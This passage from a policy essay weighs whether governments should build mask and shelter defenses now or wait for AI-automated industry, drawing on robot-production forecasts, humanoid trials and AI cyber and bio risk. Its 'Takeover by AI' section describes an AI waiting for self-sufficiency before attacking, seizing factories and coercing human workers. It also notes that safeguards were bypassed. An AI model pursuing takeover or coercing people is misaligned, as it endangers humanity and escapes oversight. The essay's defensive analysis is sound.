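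Timing also limits emergency powers, since governments tend to use them once the emergency has begun. In 2020 the machines that 3M added under its defense contracts were due to start production in June and reach full output in October. In RAND's fast scenario, half of the vital workers are infected within 79 days. Of 3M's expansion in 2020, only the spare capacity it had installed after SARS would have produced extra masks in time.

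## How far factories and building sites are automated in 2026

Installing shelter kits across the United States could take 100,000 robots that work as fast as people. The world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but output is growing so fast that there may soon be enough. Their limited skill is the larger problem, because the humanoids made today mostly move boxes and sort parts, usually more slowly than a person would. Mask production depends much less on humanoids, since ordinary machines already mold the facepieces.

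### Robot output and the gears that limit it

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022. They also asked how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027 because robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Clearly achievable rate, end of 2030 | Harder but plausible rate, end of 2030 |
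|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is the least reliable number here, because the growth starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms do far more factory work than humanoids, and their output grows by only about 9% a year.

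The part most likely to run short is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer trades the speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The fairly simple humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so

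3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

That is about 30 times the output of 2025. The true ceiling is lower, because this calculation assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer, and other industries need them too. Better hands would lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers built hands like that, reducers per robot could triple or more. Torque sensors and precise position encoders would start to run short at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful.

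Reducer makers can expand fairly easily because their work, though precise to a few micrometers, doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. Building new factories would also delay production. After a shock at the end of 2027, construction would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030.

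These ranges leave out robots that build robots and management by a superintelligent AI, both of which would raise the numbers.

### Why forecasts of a robot boom differ so much

Benjamin Todd's estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* is far higher. He thinks that if robots could replace manual workers, converted car plants might produce a billion robots a year within five years. Kokotajlo guessed in the online discussion of Todd's essay that reaching that rate would take about one year with superintelligent AI in charge.

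| Forecast | Yearly output at the start | Yearly output at the end | Time | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, plausible range | 200,000 | 5–10 million | 3 years | 6–8 months |
| Todd, without help from AI | 10,000 | 1 billion | 5 years | 3.6 months |
| Kokotajlo, with superintelligence | 10,000 | 1 billion | about 1 year | 3 weeks |

Todd converts car production into robots by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of the capacity is lost in the conversion,

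90 million × 1,500 × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

A kilogram of robot wrist is much harder to make than a kilogram of car door, however. A reader of the essay objected that materials and suppliers delay production far more often than factories do, that every robot would need time for testing and calibration, and that scaling up would take 20 years. That estimate may be too pessimistic, but the reader is right about suppliers. A billion robots with ten planetary and cycloidal reducers each would need 10 billion reducers, about 2,000 times present output. Car makers could convert some of their large gear-cutting capacity, but robot joints need finer gears.

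Todd asks manufacturing experts to check the conversion, and says that a particular sensor or other part might become the bottleneck. He calculates that without the car plants, a robot industry that doubled every year would take 17 years to reach a billion. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history.

Kokotajlo also estimated five years for a boom run by people, assuming that output could rise tenfold every year, as American aircraft production did early in the Second World War. Todd replied that wartime producers hadn't quite sustained that growth for so long. Kokotajlo's one-year guess also assumes that an AI directs every step and that governments waive their rules. Output would have to double every three weeks, but even Tesla's Shanghai plant, which was built very quickly, took eight months. The guess therefore depends on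 converting existing plants almost at once, or on untried ways of making robots. *AI 2027* describes a much slower boom, in which production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, about a year after superhuman AI. That rate is close to the top of Denain and Rivière's range, but it is reached in a third of the time.

The Denain and Rivière estimate is the most useful of the three for a government deciding what to build, because it tracks the parts. But all three estimates start from the point when robots can do the work.

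### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, opened a plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on September 12, 2026. The company says the plant can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and advertises it as a plant where robots make robots.

The humanoids there unstack and stack goods, load materials and move them around the plant alongside human operators, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Other equipment helps with final assembly, including robotic arms designed to work beside people, driverless carts and benches that rotate the half-built robot. Each robot contains more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds. Zhang and Liu's Chinese report *One Every 10 Minutes, Robots Making Robots* (2026) describes a special system that supplies the screws, sets the torque, tightens them and records the result.

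The Liuzhou reports also mention power-assisted arms that spare workers from lifting heavy parts, so people probably still do much of the fitting and wiring. Neither report gives the number of workers, and most of the details come from UBTECH. For comparison, Agility Robotics plans a staff of 500 at RoboFab, an American factory that also aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. The Liuzhou reports describe assembly, testing and storage but not the making of motors, gears or chips, so the plant is a long way from an industry that reproduces itself.

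UBTECH says a robot can leave the line every ten minutes. At that pace, making 10,000 robots takes about 1,670 hours, less than a year of ordinary day shifts. If suppliers could keep up and the line ran around the clock, the factory could make about 50,000 a year. Every finished robot also goes through more than four hours of tests (Cao 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*), so at full speed at least 24 robots would be on test at any time.

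Factories can produce far less than their stated capacity. Denain and Rivière put RoboFab's actual production at about 150 to 500 robots a year, at most a twentieth of its target. UBTECH has not yet shown that it can sell 10,000 full-size humanoids a year. It sold 921 in the first half of 2026, up from about 45 a year earlier. At that rate, a year's sales would use less than a fifth of the new plant's capacity. UBTECH's total for humanoids of all sizes was 16,123, mostly smaller models that could not do industrial work.

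Full-size robots brought in 590 million yuan, an average of about 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) each. That average price was about a quarter lower than a year before. It is close to the $100,000 that Davidson and Hadshar assumed in their payback calculation, and three times Binder's $30,000.

### Whether humanoids do useful work

In January 2026 UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said that the company's Walker S2 robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality (The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026)). A person also had to change the robot's hand when it switched tasks. UBTECH hoped to reach 80% of human performance by 2027.

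Slow robots can still pay for themselves by working long hours. At 30 to 50% of human speed, a robot that works three times as many hours as a person does the work of 0.9 to 1.5 people. At the American wage of $40,000 a year that Davidson and Hadshar used, a $90,000 robot would pay for itself in 18 to 30 months, compared with the five months they calculated. This assumes the factory has enough suitable work for the robot day and night, and ignores repairs. An investor might still accept those terms. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets thought 80% of human efficiency might be enough for factories because robots take no breaks or holidays.

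Most humanoids are not yet doing such work. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis said in the same article that most deployments in China were in research centers with government sponsorship. In June, Chan (2026) reported in *China builds 85% of the world's humanoids robots for cheap at scale* that Chinese makers had trouble finding buyers. Another article by Chan (2026), *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, described most of the machines as performative rather than functional. In September, Li (2026) wrote in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that mass production was outpacing proven demand.

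Results look better for individual jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes several trials, with all results reported by the companies. The G2 robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. In another trial it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Aitu, a maker of sewing technology, says its robots separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time when they handle a single fabric and product, and estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months.

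Aitu's robot was less impressive at a trade fair in May. It took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table, and the company's chief executive put its efficiency at 20 to 30% of a person's (Tide News's *Humanoid Robots Enter the Factory at 30% of Human Efficiency?* (2026)). The two accounts are compatible if the robot works day and night, but a 97% success rate means about one failure in every 33 attempts, and somebody has to be there to deal with it. At the car maker Zeekr, a reporter for the same outlet found that engineers had taken the humanoids out of the factory and back to the laboratory for adjustment.

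Tan Dapeng, a professor of mechanical engineering, told Tide News that humanoid robots still struggle with screws. The robot has to line up the thread first, and when a nut is slightly misshapen, an experienced mechanic corrects the angle by hand. Building one Walker robot takes more than 2,000 screws, so for now it would be hard for one humanoid to assemble another without special tools.

Western car makers report similar limits. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot made by Figure moves parts from containers into trolleys. A BMW manager said in August that such robots were still slower than people (Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026)). Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argued that simpler machines could do many of these repetitive jobs for much less money. General Motors is trying robotic arms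 and hands without legs.

Armstrong's objection applies to a factory that makes thousands of identical filters, where a conveyor or a fixed arm will usually do the job better, but it is much weaker for homes. A fixed arm can't climb stairs or move a wardrobe away from a drafty wall, so installing shelters would need robots closer to the general-purpose machines that humanoid companies promise.

### Brooks's argument about touch

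Rodney Brooks thinks those companies are training their robots on the wrong data, as he argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks has built robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his argument is detailed enough to judge on its merits.

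The usual way to teach a robot a task is to record people doing it, on video or by having them steer a robot, and train a neural network to imitate the movements. Promoters of this method point out that learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in each case engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what people need. Speech systems, for example, use signal processing from the telephone industry, which had worked out which parts of a voice listeners need to hear. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and playing back touch.

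He then shows how much people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Video of her hands would not record the pressures that guided her movements.

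Brooks adds that the networks may be learning the wrong thing, because they learn to choose an action from what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The roboticist Chris Paxton accepts that Brooks raises important points but disagrees with him in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* Much depends on how many useful jobs need a fine sense of touch. Denain and Rivière think that logistics and light manufacturing mostly don't need full dexterity, and note that the company Physical Intelligence has done very precise tasks with simple grippers. A reader of Todd's essay mentioned a two-armed robot that students built from about $30,000 of parts. It had no sensitive fingers, but it could vacuum, make a bed and cook a meal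 when a person controlled it remotely. This suggests that better software could make cheap robot hands much more useful.

The match experiment also partly supports the optimists, because the woman did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked three times the hours would do three-quarters of a person's work. But the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, so she had more sensory feedback than most robots have.

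In a newer result from September 2026, Figure tested its humanoids on household tasks in 30 homes they had never been in. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not learned from the company's data on human behavior (Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Coping with unfamiliar places is one of the hardest problems in robotics, so this is real progress. It also shows that robots can learn more from recordings of people than a strict reading of Brooks would suggest.

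It does not settle the dispute, because the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explained that a robot can fold towels with hands that only open and close, are precise to within one to three centimeters and have no sense of touch. Lighting a match or fastening a shirt button in an unfamiliar house would be a harder test. Brooks's ten-year forecast seems too long for simple factory jobs, where a few robots may already be close to paying for themselves, but it could still be right for work that needs dexterous hands.

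Installing a shelter would involve both kinds of work. Putting up a tent in a bedroom is a bit like making a bed, while pressing sealant into an uneven crack depends on force and feel. A small mistake can leave a leak, and even a tiny leak ruins most of a shelter's protection. Each added step also lowers the chance of success. If an installation had four steps and a robot completed each with Figure's 56% success rate, it would finish about one home in ten without a retry or human help.

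### Building sites

Construction has a poor record of raising output per worker, even with better tools. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in 2023 that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Productivity in the economy as a whole rose a great deal over the same period. Errors in measuring prices could explain part of the fall in construction, so they also counted houses and floor area per worker in home building, which had fallen or at best stayed flat for decades.

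Building sites are harder for robots than factories are, because a robot on a site has to move to each task over ground that changes from day to day, while a factory brings the work to the machine in the same position every time. Cynthia Brosque, who teaches construction robotics at Stanford University, told Kayt Sukel in *The Future of Construction* (2025) that robots are easiest to use while a site is still empty, for moving earth or building solar farms. She said everything gets much more complicated after the builders have laid the foundation and the site fills up.

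Even a robot that does its task well needs someone to charge it, store it and get it to the right floor. A building without a working elevator might need scaffolding just for the robot. Larger firms would also need a person to look after their fleet. These costs are small for a robot that stays on one large site for months, but they could exceed the cost of the work for a robot that spends only a few hours in each home.

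The robots that builders already use do narrow jobs. Dusty Robotics sells one that marks out a building's floor plan, and Canvas sells one that finishes drywall. A lifting arm called the MULE supports heavy blocks while a mason places them. Many other robots only monitor work on the site. Eric Wetzel's team at Auburn University uses a four-legged robot with cameras and laser scanners to record progress on construction sites, which frees engineers from collecting the data and keeps people out of dangerous areas.

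It is hard to say in general how much time these machines save. Brosque told Sukel that what works on one project may fail on the next because of cost or design, and that construction firms need a more consistent way to evaluate their trials. Layout takes up little of a project's time, so by Amdahl's law, a robot that did it instantly would barely shorten the whole job. Preventing mistakes may save more time, since a wall in the wrong place can delay every trade that follows.

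The construction industry is adopting robots slowly. Sukel cites a forecast that the market for construction robots will grow by more than 15% a year for seven years. At 15%, the market would double every five years, while humanoid production has been doubling every six months from a much smaller base. AI that made robots far more capable would change this forecast, but contractors would still have to buy the machines and learn to plan around them.

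Occupied homes are harder for robots to work in than most new buildings, because they have stairs, furniture, pets and residents. People can already handle these, so workers directed by AI could reach most homes well before robots do.

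## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive before automated industry

Robots still can't do most manual work, but the best AI models can already break into software without human help. This may be a dangerous capability, meaning one that makes mass harm much easier for people or the AI itself to cause. If such capabilities keep arriving before robots can do most physical work, a country that waits for automated factories to build its defenses will face the danger without them.

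The exposure window is the period between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the completion of the defense against it. For a country that starts only once automated industry exists, its length is

W = G + L,

where G is the gap between the arrival of the capability and the arrival of automated industry, and L is the lead time that remains even with automated industry. Suppose, with invented dates, that a capability arrives in 2028 and automated industry in 2034, and that the defense then takes two years. The window is eight years long. If the chance of an attack is 2% in each of those years, the chance of at least one attack before the defense is ready is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. If automated industry arrives first, G is negative, and with a long enough head start there is no window at all.

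### The argument from the order of arrival

The counterargument to waiting has three steps:

1. AI automates cognitive work before physical work.
2. Some catastrophic attacks need a lot of cognitive work but little industry.
3. Those attacks can therefore become much easier before factories and building sites speed up.

Davidson and Hadshar base the first step partly on the variety of physical tasks and the shortage of data on them. Office work, by contrast, produces documents and meeting notes that developers can use for training. Cognitive tasks can also be entirely virtual, so an AI can practice them without breaking equipment or waiting for deliveries.

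The technology behind AI is also improving faster than robot technology. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. Together, these gains multiply what a dollar of AI can do by at least 2.8 a year (√2 × 2), doubling it every eight months or less. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency.

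The argument holds even if AI doesn't take over all cognitive work. An attacker may need AI with only one ability, such as finding flaws in software, while the growth rates Binder calculated require machines that can do nearly every job in the supply chain. The first step of the argument is therefore fairly certain, but the second is less so because attacks differ greatly in how much physical work they take.

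### Cyberattack

An attacker can use a computer to do nearly all the work of a cyberattack. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to the model, through a program called Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

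Their head start lasted four or five months. In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that it could also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. The study comes from Anthropic, which sells competing models and has an interest in the comparison, but independent tests also show that GLM-5.3 is very capable.

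Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

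Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 had been available since August, so this level of ability took only about four or five months to spread. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured similar delays for two earlier open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag in general ability may be even shorter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it at 93 days in early December.

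Physical defenses take much longer than that to build. An American car maker needs 6 to 10 months to convert an assembly plant, so a conversion that began the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would not have been finished when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. A new factory started the same day in most Western countries would have taken until at least 2028.

Slow building matters less for cyberattacks than for other threats, because most of the defenses are software. The organizations in Project Glasswing didn't need new factories to fix the software flaws they found. But software fixes take time to reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for Firefox to work out attacks before users had received the update.

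Physical defenses matter where an attack could damage equipment, or where a hospital or power station depends on old machines that nobody can update. A power company that wanted spare large transformers in case of such an attack would wait an average of 128 weeks for them, at least six times as long as GLM-5.3 lagged behind the closed models.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the spread of this capability has been as dangerous as many people expected. In early October he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had become freely available in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. People called the flood of critical vulnerability reports later that month "Black October".

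Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He argued that finding a flaw is only one step in a harmful attack, and that defenders are working hard to patch their systems. He expects an expensive, turbulent period but no collapse. The amount of harm so far supports his view, though only a few months have passed. It doesn't count against the argument about timing, because the capability spread within those months while industry barely changed.

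### Biological attack

Biological attacks fit the second step less well because they require physical work. An AI can hack by acting directly inside computer systems, but in biology "real-world harm requires physical execution", according to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks. Somebody has to get the materials, have access to equipment and do the laboratory work.

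SecureBio also expects the danger to grow gradually, without a single clear threshold, as models become more useful for more parts of the work. The exposure window might have no obvious starting date, so a government that waited for one would probably start building defenses late.

But the attacker has far less physical work to do than a defender who must equip a whole country. So the second step can hold for biology if AI and ordinary equipment are enough for a small group to complete the laboratory work.

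*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology, and the result was reassuring. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of hands-on tasks. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

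These percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

AI helped beginners far more with biology problems solvable on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried. Together, the two studies seem to show that a lack of hands-on skill held beginners back in the laboratory.

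That explanation now looks incomplete. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, including several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*), though they can't know how many of the people who got bad advice would have failed anyway. Repeating the trial with current models would settle more than analyzing the old one further.

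Richard Moulange, who works on biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours about a test of troubleshooting in virology. Experts answered 22% of the questions in their own specialties correctly, teams of experts about 40%, and the best AI model of early 2025 about 45%. Moulange acknowledged that a written test can't measure physical skill, and that few people want to cause such harm. But he noted that past terrorist groups failed partly through basic mistakes, and he thinks AI could help attackers avoid some of these.

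*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people rely too much on attackers' inexperience for protection. Beginners can learn many basic laboratory skills within weeks or months, while expert judgment takes years. If AI can supply part of that judgment, the barrier may not last as long as a country needs to build its defenses. But test scores don't prove that AI can do this. SecureBio's index shows models improving steadily at biological tasks, but it combines computer-based tests, so it can't show whether a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory.

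Evidence from misuse is also mixed. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases between December and August in which Anthropic stopped people from using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic didn't take these cases as a sign of an imminent threat, but it concluded that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its access controls.

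The same article reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. These are only opinions, but RAND allowed three to five years for buying masks without hurry, so by the experts' estimate, a government buying at that pace would already be late.

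Better robots might not close the gap. A robot dexterous enough to install shelters might also be able to do laboratory work, which would weaken the attacker's main remaining obstacle. An attacker might need only one such robot, while a country installing shelters quickly would need about 100,000, as well as factories to make the shelter kits.

### Takeover by AI

An AI that wanted to take over the world might have to wait for automated industry, as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*, because its hardware depends on human workers. This threat could therefore arrive at about the same time as automated factories.

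In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will reach that point. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, together with the factories, mines and robots they run, could keep growing their own population without human labor. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could keep the power on and make new chips from raw materials.

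Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. In that case, better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. He doubts the hands are good enough, but he is even more concerned about energy use, durability and the cost of repairs. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying, even if its software were excellent.

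Lee's favorite example is Starship, a company that makes small wheeled robots that deliver lunch. He visited one of its sites six years before the debate and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they are still far from common. He expects that after a humanoid prototype matched a person's abilities, it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more affordable robots.

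The two also disagree about who or what will do the last few percent of each job. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and pay a person to do the rest, because this is cheaper than using a humanoid robot. People would then still be needed at mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this remaining work. She compares them to language models, which learned to write essays, answer history questions and program at around the same time because their training was broad.

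A third disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. He thinks AI systems could have the same problem. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on what those workers know, and that a more intelligent AI could do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error. She adds that a superintelligent AI might not need robots if it could direct laboratory work to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this route could plausibly take decades.

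For the next few years, Lee's view fits the state of factories better. Even UBTECH's new plant in Liuzhou appears to depend on people for much of the assembly. Over twenty years his argument is weaker, because his examples come from companies whose engineers had far less capable AI, and Cotra's forecast depends on AI becoming much better at engineering. Durability will still take time to prove, because the only way to be sure that a robot's elbow lasts for years is to run some for that long.

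Defenders don't need industry that can run without people, since a factory that is 95% automated could make masks very quickly with a small staff. If Lee is right, highly productive factories might still need people for decades, and an AI planning human extinction would have to wait that long. This is the most favorable case for building defenses late.

But even if an AI has to wait until it is self-sufficient before it attacks, defenders may not be able to use the factories, because the AI may already be running them by then. The AI could also attack as soon as it became self-sufficient, so defenders who placed their first order that day would have no protection for the whole lead time L, even though the gap G was zero. To be protected in time, they would have to use partly automated industry well before it became fully automated.

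A takeover doesn't require killing everyone. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI that relies on people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He guesses that an AI would need tens of millions of these workers because their jobs are spread around the world. Cotra thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands or even hundreds, and an AI might then find enough people it could coerce or persuade. An AI that underestimated how much it depended on people, or didn't care about its own survival, would have no reason to wait for robots to replace them.

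### Reasons to expect a shorter gap

The best objection to the argument that dangerous capabilities will come first is that faster building may not require robots. AI-directed human labor needs only advances in AI's cognitive ability, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, so it could arrive at about the same time as the dangerous capabilities.

The hypothetical shelter program from earlier, which takes 60 months today, gives an idea of what this could achieve. Suppose AI makes design four times faster, and AI-directed workers make manufacturing and installation twice as fast. Funding and approval still take as long as they do now. The program then takes

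12 + 2 + 10 + 9 + 6 = 39 months.

With robots that tripled the speed of manufacturing and installation, it took 34 months. AI-directed workers would therefore save 21 of the 26 months that robots would save, and they might be available many years earlier. This would help defenders, but the 39 months needed with AI-directed workers is still much longer than the four or five months GLM-5.3 took to catch up with the closed models. Detailed guidance for manual work could also help an untrained person in a laboratory, unless developers managed to block that use.

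AI companies could also shorten the gap by restricting their models, which would delay misuse. Project Glasswing gave defenders several months this way. SecureBio calls it an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable, a related model, to the public, and US officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions.

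SecureBio proposes a national system in which only verified users could access advanced biological capabilities by default. This might work well for closed models. But nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang's study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards, and restrictions on closed models stop helping once an open-weight model can do the same things. At the rate open-weight models are catching up, the restrictions delay misuse by months. That could be enough time to patch software or distribute stockpiled masks, but hardly enough to build a factory. A delay of years would require the developers of open-weight models to withhold these capabilities too.

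Robotics might also advance faster than Davidson and Hadshar expect. If Cotra is right that software is the main obstacle, the same progress that makes AI dangerous could make robots useful soon afterwards. But manufacturers would still have to build the robots, and in Denain and Rivière's higher estimate, the world makes 5 to 10 million humanoids a year about three years after robots can do most manual work. AI could shorten that delay, but some of it would remain even if capable robot software and a dangerous capability arrived at the same time.

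Finally, laboratory work may turn out to be hard to learn even with the best AI. Biological attacks might then remain difficult until the 2030s or beyond, giving robotics time to catch up. The 2025 trial is consistent with this, though the later analysis of its transcripts makes it less likely. Overall, it seems more likely than not that AI will make biological attacks feasible several years before industry is automated. The gap will probably be much shorter for an AI that needs robots before it can attack. AI capable of dangerous cyberattacks is already here, ahead of automated industry.

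### Signs that the gap is widening or closing

Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots the world makes. She also wants someone to map everything that AI production depends on, from power stations to chip factories, and count the people each step still needs. She guesses the total today is tens of millions. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

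Lee would mainly watch the cost of humanoids and how easy they are to repair. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but produced few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. That outcome would matter much more to a program for sealing homes than to a mask buyer.

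| What to watch | Position in 2026 | Sign of a wider gap | Sign of a narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials with beginners | Mid-2025 models gave no significant help | Newer models clearly raise success rates | Newer models still make little difference |
| Time for open-weight models to catch up in hacking | About 4 to 7 months | It keeps falling | It grows to a year or more |
| Robot reliability | Companies are still testing most humanoids | Robots need frequent repairs | Robots work for months without repair |
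| AI-directed human labor | No large program yet | Workers or regulators reject it | Installers finish homes two or three times faster |
| Time to open a new Western factory | Two years or more | It stays the same | It falls below one year |

If far fewer people were needed to sustain AI, defenders would have faster factories, but an AI would also be closer to managing without humans. Factory opening times are easier to interpret, because a fall from two years to under one would shorten the wait for masks and shelter kits. Governments could also measure that fall long before robots had replaced most workers.

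## Starting now or waiting for faster production

A government has to decide whether to start a defense now without knowing when automated industry will arrive. It can at least compare finishing dates. A project begun at time s with a lead time of L(s) finishes at

s + L(s).

Waiting brings the finish forward only if the lead time falls by more than a year for each year of waiting.

The 60-month shelter program described earlier fails this test. AI and robots would cut it to 34 months, saving 26. If they arrive in three years, a government that waits for them finishes in month 70, ten months later than one that starts today and never uses them. A government that starts today and brings them in at month 36 finishes in month 44, because by month 36 it already has the money, the design and the approval, and has done a third of the factory work.

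### A five-year project

If automation speeds up every stage, waiting for it can beat using today's methods throughout, but starting now and switching when it arrives can be faster still. Suppose a job takes five years with today's methods, and automation arrives in year 3 and cuts the whole job to one year. A project begun now finishes in year 5 if it keeps today's methods, while one begun in year 3 finishes in year 4. A project begun now that switches methods in year 3 has two-fifths of the work left, which takes 0.4 years, so it finishes in year 3.4.

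If the danger arrives in year 2, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Finish | Exposure window | Window weighted by the share of workers without masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep today's methods | year 5 | 3 years | 0.9 years |
| Wait for automation | year 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Start now, switch in year 3 | year 3.4 | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |

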